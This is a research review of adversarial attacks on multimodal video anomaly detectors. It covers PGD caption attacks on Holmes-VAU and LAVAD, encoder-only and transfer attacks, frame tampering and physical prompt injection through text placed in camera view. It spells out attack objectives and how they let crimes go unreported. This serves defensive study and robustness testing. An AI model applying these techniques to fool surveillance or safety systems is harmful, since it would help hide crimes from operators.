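The only published pixel attack on MLLM-based anomaly detectors seems to be in an appendix to the FrameShield paper (Nafez et al., NeurIPS 2025). Nafez and colleagues attacked Holmes-VAU and LAVAD with 1,000 steps of PGD. They don't state the budget in the appendix, but they say the conditions matched those of the main experiments, which suggests 0.5/255.

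Captions cut off the gradient between LAVAD's score and the pixels, so the attack needs a different objective. Nafez and colleagues chose a false caption and used PGD to make the model more likely to write it. Many other training-free detectors would pose the same gradient problem, since *Sparse Reasoning is Enough* (2025) describes captioning followed by scoring as their standard pipeline.

For an abnormal video, the target was "There is no abnormal event; everything goes normal." For a normal video, it was a sentence reporting an anomaly in which two cars have an accident. If the target caption T consists of tokens t₁ to t_L, V is the video and q the prompt, the attacker maximizes

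log p(T | V, q) = Σ log p(tₖ | V, q, t₁, …, tₖ₋₁).

When the model writes freely, each token depends on the ones it has already chosen, and the attacker can't compute a gradient through those discrete choices. The attack therefore supplies the target caption's own earlier tokens at each position, so that every term in the sum varies smoothly with the pixels. But the model later has to write the caption without this help, and if it gets an early word wrong, the rest may not match the target. The appendix doesn't report how often the models wrote the target captions.

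Holmes-VAU received 12 evenly spaced frames from each video and a prompt asking what anomalies were present. For LAVAD, the attack targeted the captioning model, BLIP-2, and the later stages scored the false captions as usual. The table compares the results with the clean figures in each system's own paper.

| System and dataset | Clean, in its own paper | Clean, in the FrameShield paper | Under PGD |
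|---|---|---|---|
| Holmes-VAU, UCF-Crime | 88.96% | 88.9% | 14.2% |
| LAVAD, UCF-Crime | 80.28% | 80.3% | 18.7% |
| Holmes-VAU, ShanghaiTech | – | 95.6% | 16.0% |
| LAVAD, ShanghaiTech | – | 91.0% | 21.4% |

All four figures under attack are far below 50%, so the attack pushed the models toward wrong answers instead of only making their output random. This is good evidence that using an MLLM does not protect a detector from an attacker with full access.

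The exact size of the drop is less certain. Nafez and colleagues say they used only half of UCF-Crime, with 150 test videos, yet their clean scores for Holmes-VAU, LAVAD and VadCLIP are all within 0.1 points of the published results. A random half of the videos should change a score noticeably. In *Auditing Frame-Level AUC in Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection*, Abdulaziz and Bondarev (2026) report that the AUROC of 16 detectors on the full 290 test videos spanned 7.6 points. When they repeatedly resampled the videos, every detector's 95% interval included the scores of all the others. Nafez and colleagues may have copied the clean figures from the original papers, in which case the clean and attacked figures come from different sets of videos. That could account for a few points, but not for a drop of more than 60.

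Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Zanella and colleagues tested their systems on ShanghaiTech, so there are no original scores to compare with. LAVAD's clean score of 91.0% is surprisingly high, since the newer AnyAnomaly reaches 79.7% and LAVIDA 85.28%. This may be partly because Nafez and colleagues use a rearranged test set with 44 abnormal and 155 normal videos, on which six of the seven older detectors they tested score above 95%.

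A more basic problem with Holmes-VAU is that its published 88.96% comes from the separate anomaly scorer, while the attack targeted the text written by the language model. The appendix doesn't say how the attacked text became frame scores. If the researchers scored the text, the clean and attacked figures measure different parts of the system. If they used the anomaly scorer, the attack harmed it only indirectly, through the vision encoder it shares with the language model, and attacking the scorer directly would probably do more damage.

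### Are multimodal detectors sturdier?

Nafez and colleagues think MLLM-based detectors have "stronger baseline robustness" than older ones, though still far too little. On UCF-Crime, Holmes-VAU keeps 14.2% and LAVAD 18.7%, compared with 7.3% for RTFM and 8.2% for VadCLIP. But MGFN, another older detector, keeps 11.8%, only 2.4 points less than Holmes-VAU.

The different attack objectives could explain gaps of this size. Against the older detectors, the attacker raised the score of every normal frame, including normal frames in abnormal videos. Against Holmes-VAU, the target caption depended on the whole video, so all frames of an abnormal video got the same reassuring caption. Let q be the share of normal frames that come from abnormal videos. Then

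overall AUROC = (1 − q) · A₁ + q · A₂,

where A₁ compares abnormal frames with frames from normal videos, and A₂ compares them with normal frames from abnormal videos. A completely successful caption attack brings A₁ down to 0. But it leaves A₂ at around 50%, because the captions no longer distinguish the frames being compared. Overall AUROC then can't fall much below q/2. If q were 20%, for example, the attack would stop at about 10%, even though the model had written every false caption perfectly. The paper doesn't give q, so it isn't possible to say how much of Holmes-VAU's 14.2% comes from this. The same limit probably applies to LAVAD, for which the appendix describes a similar procedure.

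The caption attack also optimizes for words that don't affect the verdict. To turn a normal video into a false alarm, the attacker only has to make the model report an anomaly, but the objective also rewards the model for mentioning two cars. Both target captions begin with "There is", and the verdict depends mostly on whether the next word is "an" or "no". An attack on that one word might have lowered AUROC further.

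PGD may not find the most damaging perturbation, so each attacked figure is only an upper limit on the detector's performance under the strongest attack. The limit is probably looser for the MLLMs because the attack on them was less direct. A fairer comparison would use an MLLM that outputs the probability of "Yes" as its anomaly score, so that the attacker could use the same objective as for RTFM.

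It would also use several smaller budgets. At 0.5/255, every undefended detector is far below chance, so the results can't show which one fails at the smallest budget. The budget at which each detector drops to 50% would be a better measure of robustness than the difference between 8% and 14%.

### The number of frames

Nafez and colleagues attribute Holmes-VAU's larger drop to its 12-frame input. On UCF-Crime, Holmes-VAU lost 74.7 points and LAVAD lost 61.6. Of the 13.1-point difference, 8.6 points come from Holmes-VAU's higher clean score and only 4.5 from its lower score under attack. On ShanghaiTech, Holmes-VAU lost 10.0 points more than LAVAD, of which 5.4 come from its lower score under attack.

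Even those gaps may not be reliable. Abdulaziz and Bondarev compared 120 pairs of detectors by their clean overall AUROC on all 290 UCF-Crime test videos. They could confirm a difference for only 34 pairs, and the smallest was about 2.4 points. The 4.5-point gap in Nafez and colleagues' results, from about half as many videos, could be real, but they give no confidence interval for it.

If the effect is real, LAVAD's design could also explain it. The attacker controls the captions only indirectly and has no gradient through the later steps. The attack may weaken as LAVAD replaces and summarizes the captions and averages the scores. The replacement step would help most if the attacker had altered only a few frames, because it could then use accurate captions from elsewhere in the video. It would help little if every captioned frame had a false caption.

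It is also somewhat unclear which version of LAVAD the test used. Zanella and colleagues compared several variants of BLIP-2 as the captioning model, but the appendix names only one, with a 6.7-billion-parameter language model. The researchers could have tested whether the number of frames matters by attacking Holmes-VAU with 4, 8, 12 and 16 frames and keeping everything else the same.

### Untested attackers, components and models

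Nobody seems to have published a test of either system against an attacker who lacks access to its weights. Nafez and colleagues ran two black-box attacks, which estimate the gradient by submitting many altered videos and comparing the results, but only on their own defended detector. An undefended MLLM might fail under such attacks too, or the attacker might need more queries than a real surveillance system would allow.

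The test also gave the language model 12 evenly spaced frames, bypassing Holmes-VAU's score-based selection of 16. Attacking that selection might work better. According to *MuST-VAD* (2026), the related system Holmes-VAD also uses an anomaly scorer to select frames, so it might have the same weakness.

Suppose an event fills 10% of a video, and the scorer gives its frames a score of 1 and all others 0. Holmes-VAU adds 0.1 to every score before it selects frames, so the event gets 0.1 × 1.1 / (0.1 × 1.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), or 55%, of the selection, which is about nine of the 16 frames. Now suppose an attacker lowers the event's scores to 0 and raises those of a harmless stretch, covering 20% of the video, to 1. The event's share falls to 0.1 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 1.1 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 3%, which is half a frame on average. The language model would then receive at most one frame of the event, and could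 describe the video as normal while being accurate about the frames it received.

The appendix doesn't evaluate the explanations either, although the attack works by changing text. It gives no examples of the attacked captions or figures for how many were false. This matters most for false alarms, since an operator who reads that two cars have crashed inside a laundromat will probably realise that something is wrong with the detector. A false caption that reports nothing unusual is safer for the attacker, because without an alarm the operator may never read it.

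Both systems are also old by the standards of late 2026. Holmes-VAU uses a 2-billion-parameter model from 2024, and LAVAD's captioning model is older still. There seem to be no PGD results for VERA, for the Gemini model that Yao and colleagues tested on surveillance clips, or for the three-branch detector of Kim and colleagues. Outsiders can't run a white-box attack on Gemini because Google doesn't publish its weights. VERA is the easiest of the three to test, because its MLLM is public and answers yes or no directly from the frames. Kim and colleagues' detector is more complicated to attack, because one of the branches an attacker may have to fool depends on an object tracker.

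## Attacks on the vision encoder and from substitute models

The PGD attacks on Holmes-VAU and LAVAD needed the weights of the models that write the text. Many attackers will lack these weights and may have only the detector's vision encoder, which is often public, or a different model that works in a similar way. Either can be enough to change what a model writes about an image or video, provided the attacker can alter the digital footage before the model processes it. Nearly all of the evidence comes from captioning and question answering, so applying it to anomaly detection takes some care.

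### Attacking the encoder alone

An encoder-only attack ignores the language model. The attacker picks a target image and alters the source image until the encoder returns nearly the same features for both. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, do this by minimizing

‖v(x + δ) − v(x′)‖², with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

Here x is the source image, x′ the target image, δ the perturbation and v(x) the features of x. The language model receives only the image features and the prompt, so if the perturbed source image had exactly the same features as the target, the model would have to describe it as if it were the target. The attacker needs neither the prompt nor the language model. The attack also takes little compute, because the encoder had 1.6% to 18% of the parameters in the four VLMs tested.

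In the untargeted version, the attacker maximizes the distance between the perturbed image's features and the original's. The search has to start from a slightly noisy copy because the distance and its gradient are both zero at the original image.

Zini and colleagues paired 1,000 ImageNet photographs with random targets and ran 50 steps of each attack. They then used a small language model to judge the VLMs' one-sentence descriptions. The table shows success rates at the smallest perturbation budget, about 13/255.

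| Model | Description fits the target image | Description no longer fits the original |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41.2% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM-7B | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.2% | 93.7% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% | 93.0% |

It is much easier to make a model wrong than to make it wrong in a chosen way. A thief needs a specific error, because a detector that mistakes a robbery for a fire still raises the alarm. But the thief's target is also easier than most of these random pairs, which may match completely unrelated images. The thief could use a frame from the same camera a minute before the robbery, which would show the same shelves, counter and lighting. The figures for targeted attacks may therefore understate the risk.

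Nafez and colleagues seem to have allowed changes of half a brightness level when attacking Holmes-VAU and LAVAD. The budget here is about 25 times as large, so these results don't show that attacking the encoder alone is enough when the changes are that small.

VERA and VadCLIP are natural candidates for an encoder-only attack, because both use public encoders without retraining them.

### When the features change and the answer doesn't

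Corrupting the features does not always change the answer. In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B describe 200 everyday photographs as "A coconut." with a budget of 16/255. They succeeded with 38 images, while 153 resisted the attack. For the other nine, the attack's loss was as low as in the successful cases, but the model's description didn't mention a coconut. As with the caption attack on Holmes-VAU, a low loss doesn't guarantee that the model will write the caption unaided.

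To find out where this resistance came from, the researchers converted the model's internal features into a ranking of its 152,064 tokens and measured how far the attack moved "coconut" up or down.

| Images | Change at the connector | Change at the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 38 successes | Up 5,724 places | Up 3,754 places |
| 9 with a low loss but no coconut | Up 2,274 places | Up 3,232 places |
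| 50 of the 153 resistant images | Up 3,619 places | Down 1,580 places |

In the resistant images, the corruption reached the language model, but around layers 15 to 18 of 28 the model reversed its effect and ranked "coconut" lower than it did for the clean image.

Arokiaraj and colleagues conclude that the encoder corrupts all images by a similar amount and that the language model determines whether the attack succeeds. The figures only partly support this, because the shift at the connector was more than 50% larger for images on which the attack succeeded than for those that resisted it. The encoder may therefore also affect the outcome. The evidence is also correlational and comes from one model and one target caption.

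Another of their results looks like a measurement error. After the word "A", "coconut" ranked 3,488th for all 200 images, with and without the attack. The researchers call this an architectural constant. But the word that follows "A" should depend on whether the picture shows a bird or a train, so the identical ranks suggest that this measurement didn't use the image. The ranks in the table vary between groups, so they don't have this problem.

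If language models do correct corrupted features, this may protect a detector less than it protects a captioning model, because "a coconut" is an absurd description of a train, while "normal" is the answer MLLMs already tend to give for surveillance footage. A language model that defaults to the most likely answer might resist false alarms but make a crime easier to hide. Holmes-VAU's anomaly scorer and VadCLIP would not benefit at all, because they work directly from encoder features and a language model could not correct their scores.

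### Building the attack on another model

An attacker without the detector's encoder can still try a transfer attack from a substitute model. Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) present *FMM-Attack* as the first attack on video MLLMs. It pushes both the video features and the language model's final hidden features away from their original values, and it can focus on the frames with the most movement.

The attack, which had full access to Video-ChatGPT, lowered the model's accuracy on one set of questions from 50% to 20%, while random noise lowered it only to 45%. When Li and colleagues gave the altered videos to a different model, VideoChat, its accuracy fell from 35% to 8%. However, random noise raised VideoChat's accuracy to 47%, so the test was not very precise.

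Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) later found almost no transfer in *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs*. When they used three other models to build FMM-Attack, VideoChat's accuracy stayed at about 60%. But they altered only 30% of the frames and ran 50 steps, compared with all frames and 1,000 steps in the original, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

Their own attack, I2V-MLLM, uses a substitute built for still images, such as BLIP-2. It divides the video into clips of about three frames, computes a perturbation for the first frame of each clip and copies it to the rest. With X as the K chosen frames, the attacker minimizes

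L = L_V + L_P, with |δᵢ| ≤ 16 brightness levels,

where

- L_V = 1/(N + K) · Σᵢ cos(Fᵢ(X), Fᵢ(X + δ))
- L_P = 1/N₁ · Σₙ cos(Pₙ(X), Pₙ(X + δ)) + 1/(N₁N₂) · Σₙ Σₘ cos(Pₙ(X + δ), Tₘ).

The Fᵢ are features from the encoder. N of them each describe one patch position averaged over all frames, and K each describe one frame averaged over all patches. The Pₙ are the N₁ visual vectors that the connector returns, and the Tₘ are N₂ vectors for captions that contain the correct answers. The cosine similarity cos is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. L_V and the first term of L_P push the visual features away from their original values, and the last term of L_P pushes them away from the correct description.

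The attack worked nearly as well without the right answers for that last term, using the questions alone (48.3% success, against 49.4% with the answers, in one comparison). An attacker could easily guess the question put to an anomaly detector.

I2V-MLLM, an attack built on BLIP-2, turned an average of 58.0% of correct answers into wrong ones across four video models. This figure needs a baseline because models also change some answers when an attack is ineffective. In the same tests, transferred FMM-Attack videos had a success rate of about 15% by this measure but did not lower the models' accuracy, because about as many wrong answers became right. The drop in accuracy is easier to interpret, and I2V-MLLM lowered the average from 56.0% to 26.8%.

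The attack succeeded most often on Video-LLaMA (74.9%) and VideoChat (63.1%). Both reuse visual components from BLIP-2, so against them it is partly an encoder-only attack. It also succeeded 48.4% of the time on Chat-UniVi and 45.5% on LLaVA-NeXT-Video, so sharing components seems to help the attacker but isn't essential.

Transfer requires a much larger perturbation than a white-box attack. The average success rate was 40.7% at 8 brightness levels and 18.2% at 2, barely above the 15% baseline. Even 2 levels is four times the usual budget of Nafez and colleagues. The larger change helps the attacker because rounding to whole brightness levels no longer erases it, though video compression might still weaken it.

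### Faster attacks and attacks on movement

I2V-MLLM runs 50 optimization steps for every video. *CAVALRY-V* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a network once to produce perturbations, and the network can then process a video of several minutes in seconds. The network is trained to make a substitute model, the 1-billion-parameter InternVL2.5, less likely to give the correct answer, and to shift the features of both that model's encoder and a separate image classifier.

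The attack lowered the benchmark scores of seven other models by between 6% and 14%. Gemini 2.0 Flash lost about 13% and GPT-4.1 Mini about 10%. The paper's headline figure of 22.8% is how much more the scores fell, on average, than under the next best attack, not a success rate. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the attack lowered the score by 0.18 points and the next best attack lowered it by 0.17.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the attack fails when a model can answer from stored knowledge. In their example, the model mistakes a Mercedes for a Fiat and gets two more questions wrong, but still correctly describes non-Newtonian fluids. One example is weak evidence, but the claim is plausible because perturbing a video doesn't change the model's stored knowledge. An anomaly detector can't rely on this protection, because general knowledge about shoplifting doesn't reveal whether the customer on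 camera is stealing.

The simplest attack uses an older network that classifies actions, rather than an MLLM, as the substitute model. *FeatureFool* (Tang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) takes an unrelated video, finds the frame with the most movement and runs the video through this network. It uses the network's gradients to map the pixels in that frame that most influence the classification. It then adds a faint copy of the map to every frame of the video to be disguised, without querying the target model.

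This is also the transfer test closest to anomaly detection. Tang and colleagues altered 40 clips of violence and crime, some from UCF-Crime, and asked two video MLLMs whether there was "any violent or criminal content". VideoLLaMA2 missed 77.5% of the altered clips and ShareGPT4Video missed 72.5%. When the clips were altered with a competing attack, VideoLLaMA2 missed only 7.5%, so it could evidently recognize most of them when the perturbation was ineffective.

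With 40 clips, each rate is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way. Some of the rates for rival attacks, such as 35.5%, can't come from a single pass over 40 clips, and the paper doesn't explain them. FeatureFool also changes the picture more than the paper's description, "barely perceptible", might suggest. On the ordinary action videos used to measure image quality, the typical change was about 9 brightness levels.

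Other researchers concentrate the perturbation on moving objects. Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026), in *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, attack models that describe driving videos. They select the 60 frames that best match captions of the video and perturb only the vehicles, people and other objects that a detector finds in them. They then use LanguageBind, a video encoder, to perturb the areas where those objects move, aiming to make neighbouring frames look unrelated to the model.

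On 800 driving videos, adding the second stage raised the success rate from 32.6% to 71% on Video-LLaVA and from 45% to 84.2% on Qwen2.5-VL. On Dolphins, a model specialized in driving, the rate stayed near 46%. Bin Jahlan and colleagues credit the attack on movement for the gains, but the second stage also adds more perturbation and another substitute model, either of which could have helped.

Their criterion for a successful attack is also loose. An attack succeeds if the descriptions before and after it share less than half of their distinct words. "A car stops at a red light" and "The vehicle halts at the traffic signal" share one word out of 11, so this paraphrase would count as a success. To show how much of the 84.2% success rate reflects real errors, the researchers would need to measure how often the wording changes under random noise.

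| Attack | Model the attacker needs | Objective | Frames altered | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMM-Attack | The target or another video MLLM | Move video and language features | All, or those with most movement | Accuracy fell from 50% to 20% with full access |
| I2V-MLLM | An image MLLM | Move encoder and connector features | All, in short clips | 58.0% of correct answers became wrong |
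| CAVALRY-V | A small MLLM, to train a generator | Make correct answers less likely and move features | All | Scores of seven models fell by 6% to 14% |
| FeatureFool | An action classifier | None; adds a map of its gradients | All, with one pattern | Two models missed 72.5% and 77.5% of clips |
| Attack on driving models | An image-text model and a video encoder | Separate frames from captions and from each other | 60 selected frames | Wording changed in 46% to 84% of driving videos |

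The success rates in the last column measure different things, so they don't rank the attacks.

### Would these attacks work on an anomaly detector?

Shared components are the best reason to think that attacks built on substitute models could work against video anomaly detectors. LAVAD generates its captions with BLIP-2, the same model family that Huang and colleagues used as a substitute. Their attack also transfers between tasks. Videos altered to disrupt question answering lowered Video-LLaMA's caption score from 51.6 to 3.7 out of 100, and LLaVA-NeXT-Video's from 62.0 to 38.0. An attack on LAVAD's captions might therefore work even if the attacker knew nothing about how LAVAD turns them into scores.

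Attack results from question answering may not carry over to anomaly detection, because any wrong answer counts as a success in question answering, while a thief needs the detector to answer "normal". MLLMs already tend to give that answer, so scrambling the features of a robbery may often be enough. The FeatureFool result fits this, because the attack has no target answer and both models still missed most of the crimes. Causing a false alarm is probably harder, because the attacker has to make an ordinary scene look like something specific.

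A detector also scores an event several times. Suppose a robbery spans ten windows, the attack hides it in each window with a probability of 75%, and the alarm sounds if the detector catches it in any window. If the windows were independent, the attack would hide the whole robbery only 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, of the time. In practice, neighbouring windows show the same people and may contain the same perturbation, so their results will tend to match. If they always matched, the attack would hide the whole robbery 75% of the time. The success rate on single clips is therefore a poor estimate of how often a whole event would go unnoticed.

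Repeated scoring helps an attacker who wants to cause false alarms. An attack that triggers a false alarm in 5% of independent windows has a 40% chance of causing at least one over ten windows.

An attacker can succeed without knowing which frames the detector samples. When Huang and colleagues altered 30% of the frames and left the others clean, I2V-MLLM succeeded 32.7% of the time. Copying the perturbations to the frames in between raised this to 58.0%. An attacker who alters all 300 frames in a VERA window doesn't need to know which 8 it uses. On a live feed, the attacker would have to do this for the whole event. FeatureFool's fixed pattern would be easy to add in real time, but I2V-MLLM's optimization would probably be too slow.

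Most of the models in these tests are old by the standards of late 2026, and many are small. *VMDT* (2025), a benchmark of trustworthiness in video models, found that larger models tended to be more adversarially robust, but that robustness was still low overall. An operator who can only afford to run a small model on each camera would benefit little from this trend.

A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could craft perturbations for UCF-Crime videos on BLIP-2, run VERA on the altered videos, and count the events it detects in the clean videos but misses in the altered ones at a fixed threshold. They would also need to run VERA on copies of the clean videos with random noise of the same size, to separate the attack's effect from changes that any such noise would cause.

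## Attacks that change what the scene shows

Some attacks make changes that anyone could see, unlike pixel perturbations, which are too faint for a viewer to notice and require access to the digital footage. An attacker might cut or replace part of a recording. An attacker might also change the scene itself with written text, coloured light or patterned clothing, which requires no access to the camera system.

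A tiny pixel change never alters what the scene shows, so a changed answer is always an error. A visible edit, however, can change the correct answer. If someone cuts a robbery out of a recording, a detector that calls the rest normal is right about the footage it received. If someone inserts a fight into a harmless video, a detector that still answers "normal" is wrong.

| Change | Is the event still in the footage? | Correct answer | Material in the tests below |
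|---|---|---|---|
| Frames of a crime removed or replaced | No | "Normal", with a warning about tampering | Everyday, television and simulated videos |
| Violent clip added | There is a new event | "Abnormal" | Everyday videos with added clips |
| Misleading text in view | Yes | Unchanged | Photographs, everyday videos, simulated streets and rooms |
| Coloured light | Yes | Unchanged | Photographs and a few filmed objects |
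| Patterned clothing | Yes | Unchanged | Photographs and frames from tracking videos |

None of these tests used a video anomaly detector. The study of added clips comes closest, because some of its violent clips are from XD-Violence.

### Missing an event without an attacker

Many video models take a fixed number of frames from a video, however long it is. Suppose a model takes N evenly spaced frames from a video of length T, and an event of length d starts at a random moment. The frames are T/N apart. If the event is shorter than this gap, the chance that a frame falls inside it is d divided by the gap, so

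chance of missing the event = 1 − N·d/T.

Sampling 16 evenly spaced frames from a 5-minute video leaves 18.75 seconds between frames, so the model misses a 5-second event about 73% of the time even without an attack. With the same number of frames, it misses the event 87% of the time in a 10-minute video and 98% of the time in an hour of footage.

Scoring short segments reduces this problem because the number of frames then grows with the length of the video. The table applies the formula to a 5-second event in a 5-minute video at 30 frames a second.

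| Sampling | Gap between frames | Chance that no frame shows the event | Frames processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 frames from the whole video | 18.75 s | 73% | 16 |
| 32 frames from the whole video | 9.4 s | 47% | 32 |
| 8 frames from each 10-second window, as in VERA | 1.25 s | 0% | At least 240 |
| Every sixteenth frame, as in LAVAD | 0.53 s | 0% | About 560 |

Short segments also make the event a larger share of the model's input. *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models* (2025) reports that detection of harmful content depends on the proportion of harmful frames, not their number. A 5-second event takes up one sixtieth of a 5-minute video, but half of a 10-second window centred on it.

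The disadvantage of VERA's sampling is the extra computation, since it needs at least 15 times as many frames as taking 16 from the whole video. *Leveraging Multimodal LLM Descriptions of Activity for Explainable Semi-Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes a detector that saves computation by calling its MLLM only at sparse intervals, which may bring some of the gaps back. VERA's sampling can also miss very short events. If the windows don't overlap, a half-second punch falls between the sampled frames 60% of the time.

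Sampling also complicates the attack on Holmes-VAU, because Nafez and colleagues gave the model only 12 frames per video. In a UCF-Crime test video of average length, those frames are about 11 seconds apart, so a 5-second event would fall between them more than half the time, even without a perturbation.

### Harmful clips that models leave out

Cao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, added clips of violence, crime or pornography to 200 ordinary videos. They did this in three ways:

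- Frame replacement: a 4-second clip replaces part of the video at a random point.
- Picture-in-picture: the clip plays in a corner of every frame, at 20% of the frame's width and height.
- Transparent overlay: the clip covers every frame at 50% opacity.

The researchers chose settings at which a person would easily recognise the added clip, then asked five open models directly whether the video contained that kind of content. The omission rate is the share of altered videos for which the model answered "no". The table shows averages over the three kinds of content.

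| Model | Frame replacement | Picture-in-picture | Transparent overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 100% | 71% | 100% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-32B | 93% | 79% | 76% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 97% | 99% | 93% |
| ShareGPT4Video | 98% | 98% | 95% |

The omission rate for violence was at least 90% in all 15 combinations of model and method. For crime, it ranged from 61% to 100%.

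Sparse sampling explains only part of the result for frame replacement. A model that samples 16 frames from a two-minute video would miss a 4-second clip about 47% of the time, but the omission rates are above 90%. According to the paper's overview, LLaVA-Video samples one frame per second, so it should have received about four frames of the clip, but it still answered "no" in 95% of cases. The models must often have received harmful frames and failed to report them.

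*Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?* (2026) separates failures in which the model selects few or no harmful frames from those in which it selects them but loses the harmful content during encoding and compression. Compression is a plausible cause of the picture-in-picture results, because many video models merge neighbouring patches to save computation. If a model reduces a grid of 14 by 14 patches to 7 by 7, the corner clip covers about two of the 49 remaining vectors.

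This explains the overlay results less easily, since the overlay covers every frame completely. Cao and colleagues attribute these results to the language model, because a probe on LLaVA-Video's vision encoder recognised more of the harmful videos than the full model did. That fits the earlier evidence that written answers leave out visual information. But a probe is usually trained on examples of the task, while the full model was only given a question, so part of the gap may come from the model's bias against answering "yes".

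An omission rate also needs a baseline, because a model that always says "no" would score 100%. LLaVA-Video can evidently recognise the content, since its omission rate fell below 20% for all three kinds when the corner clip was enlarged to half the frame's width and height. VideoLLaMA2 didn't improve much at any size up to 30%, but it recognised most of the crime clips in the FeatureFool study when a rival attack had little effect. The omission rates are based on only ten harmful clips per category, so the exact figures could change with a different selection.

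When the model answered "yes", its answer wasn't always based on the added clip. For some of these videos, Cao and colleagues asked the model for the time, position and content of the harmful event. In all nine published examples it gave the wrong time range, sometimes one later than the end of the video. It also described an overlaid scuffle as a crashed helicopter on a runway. Such explanations would mislead an operator who relied on them about what had happened and where to look.

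How well these results apply to surveillance depends on the type of change. Frame replacement resembles a short crime in long, uneventful footage, and picture-in-picture resembles a fight in the far corner of a car park. The transparent overlay has no close counterpart. A detector that scores 10-second windows should do better on short events than these models did, because a 4-second clip could fill 40% of a window, but it would still have trouble with small figures in a corner.

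Selecting frames by their relevance to the question, as Cao and colleagues suggest, is still open to attack. *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models* describes a faint perturbation that makes such a selector skip the harmful frames. The attack can do little when the selector keeps nearly all the frames. When it selected 128 frames, or 94% of the candidates, the number of harmful frames fell only from 4.00 to 3.25.

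### Noticing that someone has edited the video

If an attacker has removed the crime from the recording, a model can at most notice the edit. In *MVTamperBench*, Agarwal, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested whether models notice edits, using 3,487 videos. They made five versions of each video by dropping one second in the middle, covering it with a black rectangle, turning it upside down, replacing it with a second from another video, or repeating it. They then asked 45 models whether the video showed signs of tampering. The question listed examples such as blackouts and repeated frames, and each altered video had an unaltered counterpart.

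A quarter of the models had F1 scores of about 0.07 or less, and another quarter scored about 0.85 or more. Model size had almost no correlation with the score (r = 0.05). The table shows how five of the models responded to a vaguer question and to a longer edit.

| Model | One second, examples listed | One second, general question | Three seconds, examples listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.257 |
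| Qwen2-VL-72B | 0.352 | 0.009 | 0.499 |
| Aria | 0.721 | 0.151 | 0.782 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 0.721 | 0.386 | 0.805 |
| VILA1.5-40B | 0.879 | 0.458 | 0.901 |

On a balanced set, a model that always answers "yes" has 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 0.67. InternVL2.5-8B, a successor to the model in VERA, scores only slightly above that. A model that always answers "no" scores 0. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the poor results with the general question mainly to false alarms, but Qwen2-VL-7B could score 0.001 only by missing nearly all of the tampering.

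The general question is probably closer to real surveillance use, where the operator asks about crimes and accidents and may not mention tampering. The score of VILA1.5-40B, the best model in the table, fell by nearly half when the question did not list examples.

Weaker models did slightly better on the black rectangle than on the other edits, while mid-performing models had the most trouble with dropped, repeated and replaced seconds. A black rectangle is visible in a single frame, but detecting a missing second requires comparing successive frames, and sparse sampling may leave no sign of the gap.

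Moving the edit from the middle of the video to a quarter or three quarters of the way through left the scores of all eight models tested the same to three decimal places, which looks wrong. A different position should change at least a few answers, if only because the model samples different frames.

*MVTamperBench* measures whether a model notices tampering, not whether it can still name the main event after the edit. A model could fail this test and still detect a robbery that the edit left in the video. Agarwal and colleagues mention deleted evidence and looped security footage as reasons for the benchmark, but leave surveillance video for future work.

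### Text in front of the camera

An attacker normally can't edit the operator's prompt but can put text where the camera will record it. A sign saying that nothing is wrong doesn't change whether a theft occurred, so it shouldn't change the model's verdict. But MLLMs read text in images, and they don't reliably treat it as part of the scene rather than as information about the scene.

Misleading text is a general weakness of VLMs. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites the SCAM benchmark, in which such text lowered the accuracy of 99 models by an average of 26%. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (2026), Ling, Hu and colleagues placed written commands on ordinary objects in simulated streets and rooms, where ten models had to answer questions, plan tasks or navigate. The attacker didn't know the user's questions, and an attack counted as successful if the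 model's output contained a chosen word.

GPT-4o's output contained the word in 88% to 98% of cases, depending on the task and simulator, compared with 16% to 35% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ling and colleagues think Claude's rate may be lower because it reads text in images less well. Poor text reading is a bad defence for a surveillance model, which may need to read number plates.

The attack also depends on legible text. In the simulated city, its success rate against GPT-4o was 92% when the object carrying the text covered 13% of the image, 84% at 5% and only 8% at 3%. A square sign that covers 5% of a widescreen frame is about 30% as tall as the frame. In tests with a real camera, the success rate against GPT-4o fell from 93% at one metre to 36% at five metres. A doorbell camera therefore seems more exposed than a camera high above a car park, although Ling and colleagues tested neither.

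Newer models resist misleading on-screen text on some tasks but not on others. Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, added wrong answers to videos as text. On visual questions from an object-recognition benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the added answer 1.5% of the time and the open model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B 50.3%. On WorldSense, a harder set of questions, the rates were 41.0% and 73.2%, compared with 10.0% and 17.7% without the added text. Perhaps models rely more on text when they are unsure what the picture shows. If so, misleading signs would be more effective in blurry surveillance footage.

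In the test closest to anomaly detection, Chen and Ghadiyaram added speech that described harmful videos as safe, and detection of the harmful content fell by about 18%. This attack wouldn't affect VERA, which receives only video frames, but it could matter for detectors that also use the soundtrack.

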